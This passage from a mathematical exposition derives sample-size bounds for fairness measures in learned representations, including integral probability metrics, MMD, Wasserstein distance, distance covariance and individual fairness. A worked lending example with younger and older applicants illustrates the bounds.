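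$$|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le4(\alpha_1+L\alpha_2)+\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(4N(V,\alpha_1)N(H,\alpha_2)/\delta\big)}{2n_s}}.$$

The two covering numbers multiply, but their logarithms add.

Suppose the bureau holds a million records, each a vector of 100 features with length at most 1, and 5% of them belong to younger applicants. Its encoders are linear maps $h(x)=Ax$ with two outputs, where the squared entries of $A$ sum to at most 1. Its discriminators are sigmoids whose parameter vector $(\theta,b)$ has length at most 4. The slope of a sigmoid is at most $1/4$, so these discriminators are 1-Lipschitz.

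At $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.0005$, the log covering number is at most 1,659 for the encoders, which have 200 parameters, and at most 26 for the discriminators, which have three. For $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.164. If the encoder is fixed in advance, only the discriminators' covering number enters the bound, which is then 0.023.

Most of the difference comes from counting parameters that have no separate effect. The composed function applies a sigmoid to $\theta\cdot Ax+b=(A^{\top}\theta)\cdot x+b$, which is linear in the original record $x$ and has 101 parameters instead of 203. The weight vector $A^{\top}\theta$ together with $b$ still has length at most 4. By the contraction lemma and the calculation for linear functions, $R_n(V\circ H)\le\sqrt{2/n}$. The Rademacher bound is 0.024 for all encoders at once, and it remains 0.024 if the records have a million features and the same length. A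 lender's forecasts $g(h(x))$ with sigmoid heads of this size form the same class, so the accuracy term and the fairness term coincide here.

Nonlinear encoders rarely simplify like this. Maurer's inequality handles one Lipschitz discriminator at a time, which is enough if we then apply the union bound over $V$. Let $C_n(H)$ be the mean of $\frac1n\sup_h\sum_{k,i}\sigma_{ik}h_k(x_i)$, with a separate sign for every output of every example. For finite $V$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every encoder satisfies

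$$|\hat D_V(h)-D_V(h)|\le\sum_s\Big[2\sqrt2\,L\,C_{n_s}(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|V|/\delta)}{2n_s}}\Big].$$

An infinite $V$ needs a cover first, which adds $4\alpha_1$ to the bound. In the bureau's example, the result is 0.045, about twice the value from the direct calculation. For predictors with several classes, Zhang and colleagues also combine a vector-contraction lemma with a union bound over groups.

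### Unbounded functions and dependent records

The theorem holds for any functions with finite averages, but the bounds on its right-hand side need several conditions. If the discriminators take values in $[a,b]$, the bounds are multiplied by $b-a$. If $V$ consists of the functions $z \mapsto cz$ for all real $c$, then $D_V(h)$ is 0 when the groups have equal mean outputs and infinite otherwise. Sample means almost never agree exactly, so $\hat D_V(h)$ is almost always infinite, even for a perfectly fair encoder.

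Excluding large multiples of $z$ does not help if the encoder's outputs are unbounded. Suppose an encoder outputs 1,000,000 for one in a million younger applicants and 0 for all other applicants, younger or older. With the single discriminator $v(z)=z$, the population value is 1. A sample with 500 younger applicants has a 99.95% chance of containing no applicant with the large output, in which case the sample value is 0.

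*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* shows that, for a fixed encoder, the sample value converges to the population value under a weaker condition. The function $\sup_{v\in V}|v(z)|$ must have a finite mean in both groups, and the entropy of $V$ on the sample, divided by the sample size, must tend to 0 at every scale. The example meets these conditions, so its sample value converges, but no single sample size guarantees an accurate value for every population of this kind.

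Dependence within a group reduces its effective size. If the 500 younger applicants come from 50 households, with ten identical records each, their average contains only 50 independent values. In the finite example, the younger group's term rises from 0.135 to 0.43.

Padala and Gujar (*FNNC*, 2018) avoid the transfer theorem by treating a whole batch of people as one observation. They compute the parity gap in each of $B$ batches and average the results. The batches are independent, so a covering-number bound applies, with $B$ in place of $n$. But 50,000 people in batches of 500 count as only 100 observations. The average batch gap also exceeds the population gap. If a rule approves each person with probability $1/2$ and each batch has 250 members of each group, the population gap is 0 and the average batch gap is 0.036.

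### Small groups

As with parity gaps, the bound is vacuous if one group is very small, however large the other is. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, found the same when studying whether a fair classifier stays fair in another population. They bound the difference in false positive rates in the new population by the difference in the old one plus, for each group, a distance between the two populations. Each distance is an IPM whose discriminators mark where two classifiers in $H$ disagree. Ordinary accuracy bounds use a single distance between the whole populations, which a small group hardly affects.

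Their bound also has a sampling term,

$$8\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number of people with a negative label from each group in each population. For linear classifiers with ten features and a threshold, bringing this term down to 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$ takes about 2.2 million people in each of the four samples.

When the sensitive attribute is continuous, such as exact age, each value usually occurs at most once in the sample. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) therefore compares the people near each age with the whole population and averages the resulting IPMs over ages. To estimate the distribution at one age, it gives more weight to people of similar age. A wider age window includes more people but adds bias. For discriminator classes of moderate size, the best width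 shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$. The objective then still obeys a uniform bound, with error of order $n^{-2/5}$ up to logarithms. Halving this error takes 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

### Discriminators and compositions that are too rich

If $V$ contains every function with values in $[0,1]$, then $D_V(h)$ is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. Suppose the representation has the same continuous distribution in both groups, so that $D_V(h)=0$. With probability 1, no two people in the sample have the same representation, so some $v$ equals 1 on all sampled older applicants and 0 on all sampled younger ones. The sample value is therefore 1 at every sample size, even for a single fixed encoder. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes this failure using a norm twice as large, so its sample value is always 2.

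Restricting $V$ alone is not enough either. Let $V$ contain only the discriminator with $v(z)=1$ if $\sin z>0$ and 0 otherwise, and let the encoders be $h_t(x)=tx$ for all $t>0$. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ for both older and younger applicants, every encoder is perfectly fair. Yet by Kronecker's theorem, some $t$ gives the value 1 to all sampled older applicants and 0 to all younger ones. The composed class therefore has infinite VC dimension despite having only one parameter, and the gap between sample and population unfairness is 1 at every sample size.

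One remedy is to make the discriminator $v$ Lipschitz and give the encoders a finite cover. If $v(z)=(1+\sin z)/2$, which is $\tfrac12$-Lipschitz, and $t\le100$, then 10,000 encoders cover the class at scale 0.005, and the bound for 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants is 0.153. Making $v$ Lipschitz without limiting $t$ would not help, because the encoders would still have no finite cover.

The discriminator need not be Lipschitz if the composed class has finite VC dimension. The original discontinuous $v$ also works if $t$ is limited to $[0,100]$, because each person's label changes at most 31 times over that range, so the number of labellings grows only in proportion to $n$. A threshold applied to a linear encoder is a linear classifier of the original record. For ten features, the composed class therefore has VC dimension at most 11, and the bound is the 0.68 already found for the parity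 gaps of linear classifiers. By the averaging argument above, the same bound holds for the sigmoid discriminators of Kim and colleagues with unlimited $\theta$. For a fixed encoder with two outputs, the VC dimension is 3 and the bound falls to 0.43.

For other discontinuous discriminators, a margin condition can replace these assumptions, as in von Berg and colleagues' ramp argument for the sign function.

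### Learned and fixed encoders

The supremum over $H$ is necessary when the bureau chooses its encoder using the same data. Suppose the class contains an encoder that outputs 0 for every sampled record and the applicant's age group for every other record. Its sample value is 0 under any discriminator class, but its population value is close to 1 if some discriminator can tell the two outputs apart.

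A less extreme class can also mislead. Suppose each of a million encoders outputs yes or no independently at random, with a 50% chance of yes for older applicants and 40% for younger ones. Each encoder has a population gap of 0.1, but on a sample of 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants, a few dozen of the million have a gap below 0.01, and training selects exactly these encoders.

If the bureau instead tests a finished encoder on fresh data, $H$ has only one member, so the two-sided bound depends only on the complexity of $V$. Kong and colleagues give separate theorems for the two cases. For a fixed encoder, their error term contains only the entropy of $V$. For all encoders at once, it also includes the entropy of $H$ at a scale inversely proportional to the discriminators' Lipschitz constant, as in the product of covers above.

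An encoder that is unfairer than it looks is worse for the bureau than one that is fairer than it looks, and the bound in that direction is better. For a fixed encoder, the sample value is on average too high:

$$D_V(h)=\sup_{v\in V}\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_0(v\circ h)-\hat\mu_1(v\circ h)]\big|\le\mathbb{E}\,\hat D_V(h).$$

Replacing one member of group $s$ changes $\hat D_V(h)$ by at most $1/n_s$. McDiarmid's inequality and a union bound over a finite class of encoders then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h\in H$,

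$$D_V(h)\le\hat D_V(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(|H|/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big)}.$$

The added term does not depend on the discriminator class $V$. A rich $V$ makes the sample value larger, so fair encoders may fail the test, but it does not increase the risk of passing an unfair one. Total variation is the extreme case, where the bound is valid but useless because the sample value is always 1.

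The table shows both bounds for 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants at $\delta=0.05$.

| Encoders | Discriminators | Two-sided error | Largest understatement of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.102 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.160 | 0.133 |

If the bureau must take its fresh data from the training data, it can train on half of the people and test on the other half. The allowance for understatement is then 0.079, compared with 0.102 for choosing among a thousand encoders on all the data. The split gives a smaller allowance whenever there are more than 20 encoders. But it raises the two-sided error from 0.136 to 0.149, because the smaller test sample can overstate unfairness by more.

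Luo and colleagues require a learning algorithm to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an encoder whose largest parity gap over all heads is at most $\varepsilon$. They note that there may be no useful algorithm that can do this when $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the dataset are all very small. The test above runs into this difficulty even for heads in $V$. With 500 younger applicants and $\delta=0.05$, its allowance is 0.056, so no encoder can pass at $\varepsilon=0.05$, even with a sample value of 0.

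### Wasserstein distance

If $V$ contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, $D_V(h)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move one group's representations to match the other's. This $V$ covers every sufficiently smooth head, but its entropy exponent is the number $k$ of encoder outputs, so for $k\ge3$ the error is of order $n^{-1/k}$ even for a fixed encoder. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* derives this rate for representations in a bounded convex region.

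If two groups of 10,000 people both have representations distributed uniformly on the ten-dimensional unit cube, their distributions are identical. But the earlier calculation with distances to the nearest sample point shows that the groups will still appear at least 0.093 apart on average.

A better estimator cannot remove this difficulty. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that when $k\ge3$, every estimator has an expected error of at least order $(n\log n)^{-1/k}$ for some pair of distributions on the $k$-dimensional cube. This nearly matches the error from computing the distance between the two samples.

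They also bound the error over all linear encoders from $d$ features to $k$ outputs whose matrices have orthonormal rows. If the data have light tails, the expected largest distance between the sample and population distributions of the representation is, up to a factor that does not depend on $n$ or $d$, at most

$$n^{-1/k}+\sqrt{\frac{dk\log n}{n}}\qquad(k\ge3).$$

The proof first bounds the mean distance for each fixed encoder, which gives the slow term. It then covers the set of encoders and shows that the distance stays close to its mean for every encoder in the cover, which gives the second term. Choosing the encoder from the data therefore adds only an error of the usual order. For $d=100$, $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.12 before constants. With a billion people, they are 0.13 and 0.005.

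The slow term describes how much the sample overstates the distance. The one-sided argument above also works for Wasserstein distance, with a cover of the encoders in place of $|H|$, so for bounded data the sample can understate unfairness only by order $\sqrt{dk\log n/n}$. A small sample distance is therefore good evidence of fairness, but with ten outputs even a fair encoder will not have a small sample distance unless the sample is enormous.

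Smaller discriminator classes avoid the slow rate. Niles-Weed and Rigollet consider Lipschitz functions that depend on only $j$ linear combinations of the coordinates, so the exponent in the rate depends on $j$ instead of the full dimension. But finding the best combinations is hard. They show that algorithms that access the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions can need exponentially many averages as the dimension grows.

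Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, use the functions $\max(0,\theta\cdot z+b)$ with $\|\theta\|=1$ and $|b|\le1$, on representations of length at most 1. They prove an error bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that does not depend on the dimension. Their theorem compares two fixed distributions, so a bound for a learned encoder must also include the complexity of $H$. For linear encoders $Ax$ with $\|A\|\le1$ and records of length at most 1, this changes the bound little, because the contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the composed class by $2/\sqrt n$.

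### Adding a fairness penalty to the risk

In practice, methods rarely minimise $D_V$ alone, since an encoder that outputs 0 for everyone would be optimal. Kim and colleagues, like Kong and colleagues, add it to the risk with a weight $\lambda>0$. They choose an encoder $h$ and a head $g$ that minimise the sample version of

$$J(g,h)=L(g\circ h)+\lambda D_V(h).$$

Suppose that on the sample all risks are within $\varepsilon_L$ of their population values and all IPM objectives are within $\varepsilon_D$. Then $\hat J$ is within $\varepsilon_L+\lambda\varepsilon_D$ of $J$ for every pair. Let $(\hat g,\hat h)$ minimise $\hat J$ and let $(g^*,h^*)$ minimise $J$. As with ordinary empirical risk minimisation,

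$$J(\hat g,\hat h)\le\hat J(\hat g,\hat h)+\varepsilon_L+\lambda\varepsilon_D\le\hat J(g^*,h^*)+\varepsilon_L+\lambda\varepsilon_D\le J(g^*,h^*)+2(\varepsilon_L+\lambda\varepsilon_D).$$

In one example, there are 1,000 encoders, 1,000 heads that also serve as discriminators, and 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants. If each of the two uniform bounds may fail with probability 0.025, then $\varepsilon_L=0.030$ and $\varepsilon_D=0.138$. The excess objective is at most 0.09 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.34 for $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1$, most of the bound comes from the fairness term, even though both terms use the same encoders and heads.

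Increasing $\lambda$ cannot remove this error. Since every risk lies between 0 and 1, rearranging the excess-objective bound gives, for any other encoder $h$,

$$D_V(\hat h)\le D_V(h)+2\varepsilon_D+\frac{1+2\varepsilon_L}{\lambda}.$$

The last term vanishes as $\lambda$ grows, but $2\varepsilon_D=0.28$ remains.

Instead of adding a penalty, the bureau can minimise the risk over encoders with $\hat D_V(h)\le\tau$, for a chosen limit $\tau$. Kong and colleagues show that, for their objective, the corresponding set contains every encoder with a population value of at most $\tau-\varepsilon_D$ and none with a value above $\tau+\varepsilon_D$. The uniform bound gives the same result here. The chosen encoder therefore has $D_V(\hat h)\le\tau+\varepsilon_D$, and the risk of the chosen predictor is at most $2\varepsilon_L$ above the lowest risk among encoders with $D_V(h)\le\tau-\varepsilon_D$.

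All this assumes that training finds the best discriminator for each encoder. Kim and colleagues instead take a few gradient ascent steps, for example five, on the discriminator at each update. Park and colleagues start from many random parameters and keep the largest value found, because a single search often stops at a local optimum. If the search falls short of the sample supremum by at most $\rho$, the excess objective grows by at most $\lambda\rho$. But the population value can exceed the reported sample value by as much as $\varepsilon_D+\rho$, and adding applicants to the sample reduces only $\varepsilon_D$.

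## Fairness objectives that are not differences of averages

The transfer theorem relies on two features of the IPM objective. The objective is a supremum of absolute group differences, and each difference compares two averages with one term per person, as Hoeffding's inequality and Rademacher complexity require. Many fairness objectives lack the second feature. Some average over pairs or larger sets of people, and others involve distributions for which the sample has little data, such as the distribution of representations among applicants of one exact age.

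### Averages over pairs of people

Suppose an objective averages a function $q_h(z,z')$ with values in $[0,1]$ over all pairs of people in the sample. The pairs are not independent, because each person belongs to $n-1$ of them. But if we split the sample into $n/2$ disjoint pairs, the values of $q_h$ on these pairs are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average $W(h)$.

The average over all pairs, $U(h)$, obeys the same bound. It equals the mean of $W(h)$ over all ways of ordering the sample before splitting it. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(U-\mathbb{E}U)}\le\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(W-\mathbb{E}W)}$, and the rest of Hoeffding's proof goes through. Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contains this argument. With the union bound, every $h$ in a finite class satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

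$$|U(h)-\mathbb{E}U(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is $\sqrt2$ times the finite-class bound. For a million functions and 10,000 people, it is 0.042 instead of 0.030. For infinite classes, the mean of the largest error is at most $2R_{n/2}(q\circ H)$, where $q\circ H$ is the class of functions $q_h$. Averages over sets of $k$ people work the same way, with $n/k$ in place of $n$. So averaging over pairs increases the bound by only a constant factor, provided the functions $q_h$ form a simple class.

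### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel $K(a,b)$ is a similarity score for two representations that equals an inner product $\langle\Psi(a),\Psi(b)\rangle$ of feature vectors, possibly with infinitely many coordinates. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $K(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2}$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two groups' mean feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(h)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(h(X))\mid S=0]-\mathbb{E}[\Psi(h(X))\mid S=1]\,\big\|.$$

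By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is the IPM whose discriminators are the functions $v(z)=\langle w,\Psi(z)\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le1$. The transfer theorem therefore applies to MMD, and for kernels with values in $[0,1]$ a direct calculation is simple. The error of the sample MMD is at most the length of the error in the difference of mean vectors. The mean of that length is at most $\sqrt{1/n_0+1/n_1}$, and replacing one member of group $s$ changes it by at most $\sqrt2/n_s$. McDiarmid's inequality and a union bound over encoders give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

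$$|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}(h)-\mathrm{MMD}(h)|\le\Big(1+\sqrt{\log(|H|/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}}.$$

For a thousand encoders, 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.19, although there are infinitely many discriminators.

In training, however, researchers often use the squared MMD, which is easier to differentiate. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}K(a,a')+\mathbb{E}K(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}K(a,b),$$

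where $a,a'$ are independent representations from one group and $b,b'$ from the other. Each term is an average over pairs. The unbiased estimator uses only pairs of different people:

$$\frac1{n_0(n_0-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}K(a_i,a_j)+\frac1{n_1(n_1-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}K(b_i,b_j)-\frac2{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}K(a_i,b_j).$$

Squaring the sample MMD instead also counts each person's similarity to themselves, which makes the result too large on average. Suppose an encoder is perfectly fair and the similarity between two random people averages 0.5. With groups of 9,500 and 500 applicants, the squared sample MMD then averages 0.001, while the unbiased estimator averages 0 and is negative on some samples.

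Small values of the square are easy to misread, since a squared MMD of 0.01 means an MMD of 0.1.

### Many tasks instead of many people

*Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimator to train one encoder for many prediction tasks. In the lending example, the tasks could be different loan products, each with its own applicants. The sample has $T$ tasks drawn independently from a population of tasks, and each task has $n$ people from each of the two groups. The question is whether an encoder that looks fair on these tasks will be fair on a new one.

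Write $d_t(h)$ for the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD on task $t$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every encoder satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(h)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Td_t(h)+C_1\frac{L_d}{T}\,\mathcal R+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The mean on the left is over new tasks, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $L_d$ is the Lipschitz constant of the estimator as a function of all $2n$ representations in a task. The quantity $\mathcal R$ is the largest signed sum of all encoder outputs in the sample, averaged over random signs, with a separate sign for each output of each person.

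The proof treats each task as a single observation. Because the estimator is unbiased, the mean of $d_t(h)$ over tasks and people equals the left-hand side, and the usual symmetrisation applies to $T$ independent terms. Each term depends on many encoder outputs, so the proof then uses vector contraction.

Moving one representation by a distance $s$ changes the estimator by at most $4L_Ks/n$, where $L_K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel in each argument. If all representations move, their individual distances sum to at most $\sqrt{2n}$ times the length of the combined movement. The Lipschitz constant $L_d$ is therefore of order $L_K/\sqrt n$, and Oneto and colleagues use the bound $8L_K/\sqrt n$.

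The signed sum grows at the opposite rate. For encoders $h(x)=\sigma(Wx)$ with $r$ outputs, where the squared entries of $W$ add up to at most 1, inputs have length at most $B$ and the activation $\sigma$ is $L_\sigma$-Lipschitz, $\mathcal R$ is at most $L_\sigma B\sqrt{2rnT}$. Multiplying gives

$$\frac1T\cdot\frac{8L_K}{\sqrt n}\cdot L_\sigma B\sqrt{2rnT}=8\sqrt2\,L_KL_\sigma B\sqrt{\frac rT}.$$

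The complexity term is $32L_KL_\sigma B\sqrt{r/T}$, including a factor of 2 from symmetrisation and $\sqrt2$ from vector contraction. For a Gaussian kernel, a sigmoid activation, $B=1$, two outputs ($r=2$) and 1,000 tasks ($T=1000$), it is 0.22. This value does not depend on the number of people per group in each task.

Some dependence on $T$ alone is unavoidable, because even with unlimited data on each task, the training tasks may by chance be easier to make fair than others. But the cancellation hides part of the benefit of more people. If all tasks had the same two distributions, we could pool the data into groups of $nT$ people, and the error would shrink as $nT$ grows.

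Oneto and colleagues contrast their rate $\sqrt{r/T}$ with the rate $\sqrt{r/n}$ for an encoder learned on one task, and note that $T$ can be much larger than $n$. Their bound concerns the average squared MMD over new tasks, whereas the single-task bound concerns the task that supplied the data. If that average is 0.01, Markov's inequality still allows one new task in ten to have a squared MMD of 0.1. Taking the square root to bound MMD itself also slows the rate, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many tasks when the sample term is zero.

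They also trained encoders with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance. The theorem does not cover the Sinkhorn divergence because the proof would need its bias and Lipschitz constant, which they did not have.

### Continuous sensitive attributes

If $S$ is exact age, Kong and colleagues measure unfairness by

$$F(h)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\sup_{v\in V}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[v(h(X))\mid S]-\mathbb{E}[v(h(X))]\,\big|.$$

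Two people have exactly the same age with probability 0, so the sample contains at most one person for the first inner average. Estimating the average from that one person does not work. Suppose the representation is a single number, uniform on $[0,1]$ at every age, and the discriminators are thresholds. Then $F(h)=0$. A single person with representation $u$ differs from the whole population by $\max(u,1-u)$, which averages 0.75. The estimate of $F(h)$ therefore stays near 0.75 however large the sample is.

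Kong and colleagues instead estimate the distribution at person $i$'s age from everyone else, with weights

$$w_{ij}=\frac{k\big((S_j-S_i)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{l\ne i}k\big((S_l-S_i)/\eta\big)},$$

where $k$ is a symmetric bump function, such as a Gaussian density, and $\eta$ is the width of the age window. The sample objective is

$$\hat F(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{v\in V}\Big|\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(w_{ij}-\frac1{n-1}\Big)v(h(X_j))\Big|.$$

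The bias from including people of other ages is of order $\eta^2$. The term of order $\eta$ cancels because $k$ gives equal weight to slightly older and slightly younger people. This bound on the bias requires the joint density of the record and age to be twice differentiable in age, and the density of age to lie between two positive constants. About $n\eta$ people fall inside the window, so the random error is of order $1/\sqrt{n\eta}$ for one discriminator and one encoder.

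Their theorem for learned encoders, with $L$-Lipschitz discriminators, gives a uniform error of order

$$\eta^2+\frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n\eta}}\Big(1+\log N\big(V,\tfrac12\sqrt{\eta/n}\big)+\log N\big(H,\tfrac1{2L}\sqrt{\eta/n}\big)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Learning the encoder adds the last covering number, but the bias term does not depend on the encoder or discriminator class. If encoders and discriminators together have $D$ parameters, the logarithms of the covering numbers sum to order $D$, up to a factor of $\log n$. The best window width is then about $(D/n)^{1/5}$ and the error about $(D/n)^{2/5}$, compared with $(D/n)^{1/2}$ for two groups of fixed proportions.

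For a million people, 200 encoder parameters and three discriminator parameters, these rates are 0.033 and 0.014, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed encoder, the first rate falls to 0.006. The constant in the theorem is unspecified, and the result holds only for sufficiently large $n$, so we can use it to describe how the error shrinks but not to certify a particular encoder.

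Smoothing does not rescue every measure of difference. Kong and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure based on ratios of probabilities, fails completely here. Between the weighted sample and the full sample it equals

$$\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}\log\big((n-1)w_{ij}\big),$$

which depends only on people's ages. Every encoder that gives different people different representations gets the same score.

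Computation also limits the choice of discriminators. The objective contains $n$ suprema, one per person, and with most discriminator classes each needs its own numerical search. Kong and colleagues use the discriminators of MMD because each supremum then has a closed formula.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance measures dependence between a sensitive attribute and a representation without a window width. Let $(S,R)$ be a person's attribute and representation, and let $(S',R')$ and $(S'',R'')$ belong to two other people drawn independently. The squared distance covariance is

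$$\mathrm{DC}(S,R)=\mathbb{E}|S-S'|\,\|R-R'\|-2\,\mathbb{E}|S-S'|\,\|R-R''\|+\mathbb{E}|S-S'|\;\mathbb{E}\|R-R'\|.$$

It is never negative, and for variables with finite second moments it is 0 exactly when $S$ and $R$ are independent. The last term is a product of two averages over pairs, so an unbiased estimate of it needs four different people. The usual estimator averages a function over all sets of four people in the sample. For bounded representations and a fixed finite class of encoders, the argument for pairs therefore gives a uniform bound with $n/4$ in place of $n$, which doubles the error.

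For two groups, distance covariance is a rescaled MMD. If one group has population share $\rho$, expanding the definition gives

$$\mathrm{DC}(S,R)=4\rho^2(1-\rho)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2,$$

with the kernel $K(a,b)=\frac12(\|a\|+\|b\|-\|a-b\|)$. The factor in front is 0.25 for equal groups but only 0.009 when one group makes up 5% of the population. An error of 0.001 in the distance covariance can then hide a squared MMD of 0.11, so small groups remain as hard to protect as before.

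Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, train a neural encoder to have high distance covariance with the outcome and low distance covariance with the sensitive attribute. A third term pulls the representation towards a Gaussian distribution. They assume that the $p$ input features lie in $[0,1]$, that outcome and attribute are bounded, and that each output of the best encoder is $\beta$-Hölder smooth, which roughly means that it has $\beta$ bounded derivatives. The expected excess of the whole objective over its minimum is then at most of order

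$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}.$$

This rate is slower than $n^{-1/2}$ because the network must grow with the sample size to approximate an arbitrary smooth encoder. Ignoring logarithms, the network has $M=n^{p/(2\beta+p)}$ parameters, so the sampling error $\sqrt{M/n}$ and the approximation error $M^{-\beta/p}$ are both of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$. The sampling error has the same form as for an ordinary risk, so using sets of four people does not cause the slower rate.

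With ten features and $\beta=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, and halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues also applied their method to occupational biographies, using 768 features from the language model BERT and 255,710 training examples. The rate there is 0.98 at $\beta=1$, so the theorem cannot explain why the method works on this data.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, train the encoder and a head together. Their objective is the cross-entropy loss of the head, plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the distance covariance with the attribute, minus a multiple $\mu$ of the distance covariance with the label. The features lie in $[0,1]^p$, the attribute is bounded, and the best encoder and head have smoothness $\beta_g$ and $\beta_f$. Up to logarithms, the expected excess $\Delta$ of the objective is at most of order

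$$n^{-\beta_f/(2\beta_f+p)}+n^{-\min(\beta_f,1)\,\beta_g/(2\beta_g+p)}+n^{-\beta_g/(2\beta_g+p)}.$$

The first term is the error from learning the head, and the third is the error from learning the encoder. The middle term arises because an error in the representation changes the head's input. If the head is rougher than Lipschitz, with $\beta_f<1$, it can magnify small errors. For $p=10$, $\beta_g=1$ and $\beta_f=1/2$, the slowest-decaying term is $n^{-1/24}$, compared with $n^{-1/12}$ for a Lipschitz head.

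A small excess in the whole objective does not imply a small excess in its fairness term, because a less fair encoder may make up for it with better predictions. Shi and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the best encoder $g_0$ is unique up to rotations, reflections and shifts, which leave all distances unchanged. For the learned encoder $\hat g$ they then show

$$\mathrm{DC}(S,\hat g(X))\le\mathrm{DC}(S,g_0(X))+\frac{2\Delta}\lambda+c\,\mathrm{dist}(\hat g,g_0),$$

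where $c$ depends on the weights and the size of the attribute, and the distance is the root-mean-square difference after the best alignment. If the objective grows quadratically around $g_0$, this distance is of order $\sqrt\Delta$, which turns a rate of $n^{-1/12}$ into $n^{-1/24}$. The bound compares the encoder with the unknown $g_0$, whose own distance covariance need not be small. A uniform bound over a fixed class is more useful to an auditor, because it starts from the value measured on the sample. Both papers' rates also assume that training finds the minimiser of the sample objective, which gradient descent may not do.

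### Individual fairness

Individual fairness means that a predictor treats similar people similarly. A metric $d(x,x')$ between 0 and 1, given in advance, measures how different two people are for the task. The prediction $h(x)$ is again between 0 and 1, such as the probability of approving a loan. Perfect metric-fairness requires $|h(x)-h(x')|\le d(x,x')$ for every pair of people $x$ and $x'$.

No sample can certify this requirement, because it concerns the worst pair. If the predictor violates it only for a small set of people, a sample may contain none of them. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, also show that the requirement can make an easy learning problem intractable. In their example, a simple linear classifier predicts every label correctly. This classifier is perfectly fair under one metric, which imposes almost no constraint. A second metric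 gives each person a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label, so every perfectly fair predictor has an error rate of 1/2. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient learner that must always be perfectly fair therefore has an error near 1/2 under both.

They relax the requirement by allowing a share of pairs to violate it and by adding a slack $\gamma$:

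$$F_\gamma(h)=P\big(|h(x)-h(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the population. On the sample, $\hat F_\gamma(h)$ is the share of violations among disjoint pairs. For a finite class, the finite-class bound applies directly to these pairs, giving 0.042 for a million predictors and 10,000 people.

Infinite classes need another step because the violation indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so the contraction lemma does not apply. Rothblum and Yona replace the jump by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as $|h(x)-h(x')|-d(x,x')$ goes from $\gamma$ to $\gamma+1/G$. The ramp is $G$-Lipschitz. It never exceeds the indicator for slack $\gamma$ and is never below the indicator for slack $\gamma+1/G$, so

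$$F_{\gamma+1/G}(h)\le\mathbb{E}\,\text{ramp}\le\widehat{\text{ramp}}+\text{error}\le\hat F_\gamma(h)+\text{error}.$$

The population guarantee therefore has more slack than the sample measurement. A steeper ramp reduces the extra slack, $1/G$, but increases the complexity term, which is multiplied by $G$.

For linear predictors $(1+w\cdot x)/2$ with $\|w\|\le1$ and $\|x\|\le1$, a million people, $G=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the error in their theorem is 0.85. Most of this comes from generous constants. The contraction lemma without absolute values allows a different function for each pair, so it handles the metric directly. It gives an error of

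$$4G\,R_m(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for $m$ disjoint pairs, which is 0.030 in this example. With 10,000 people it is 0.30.

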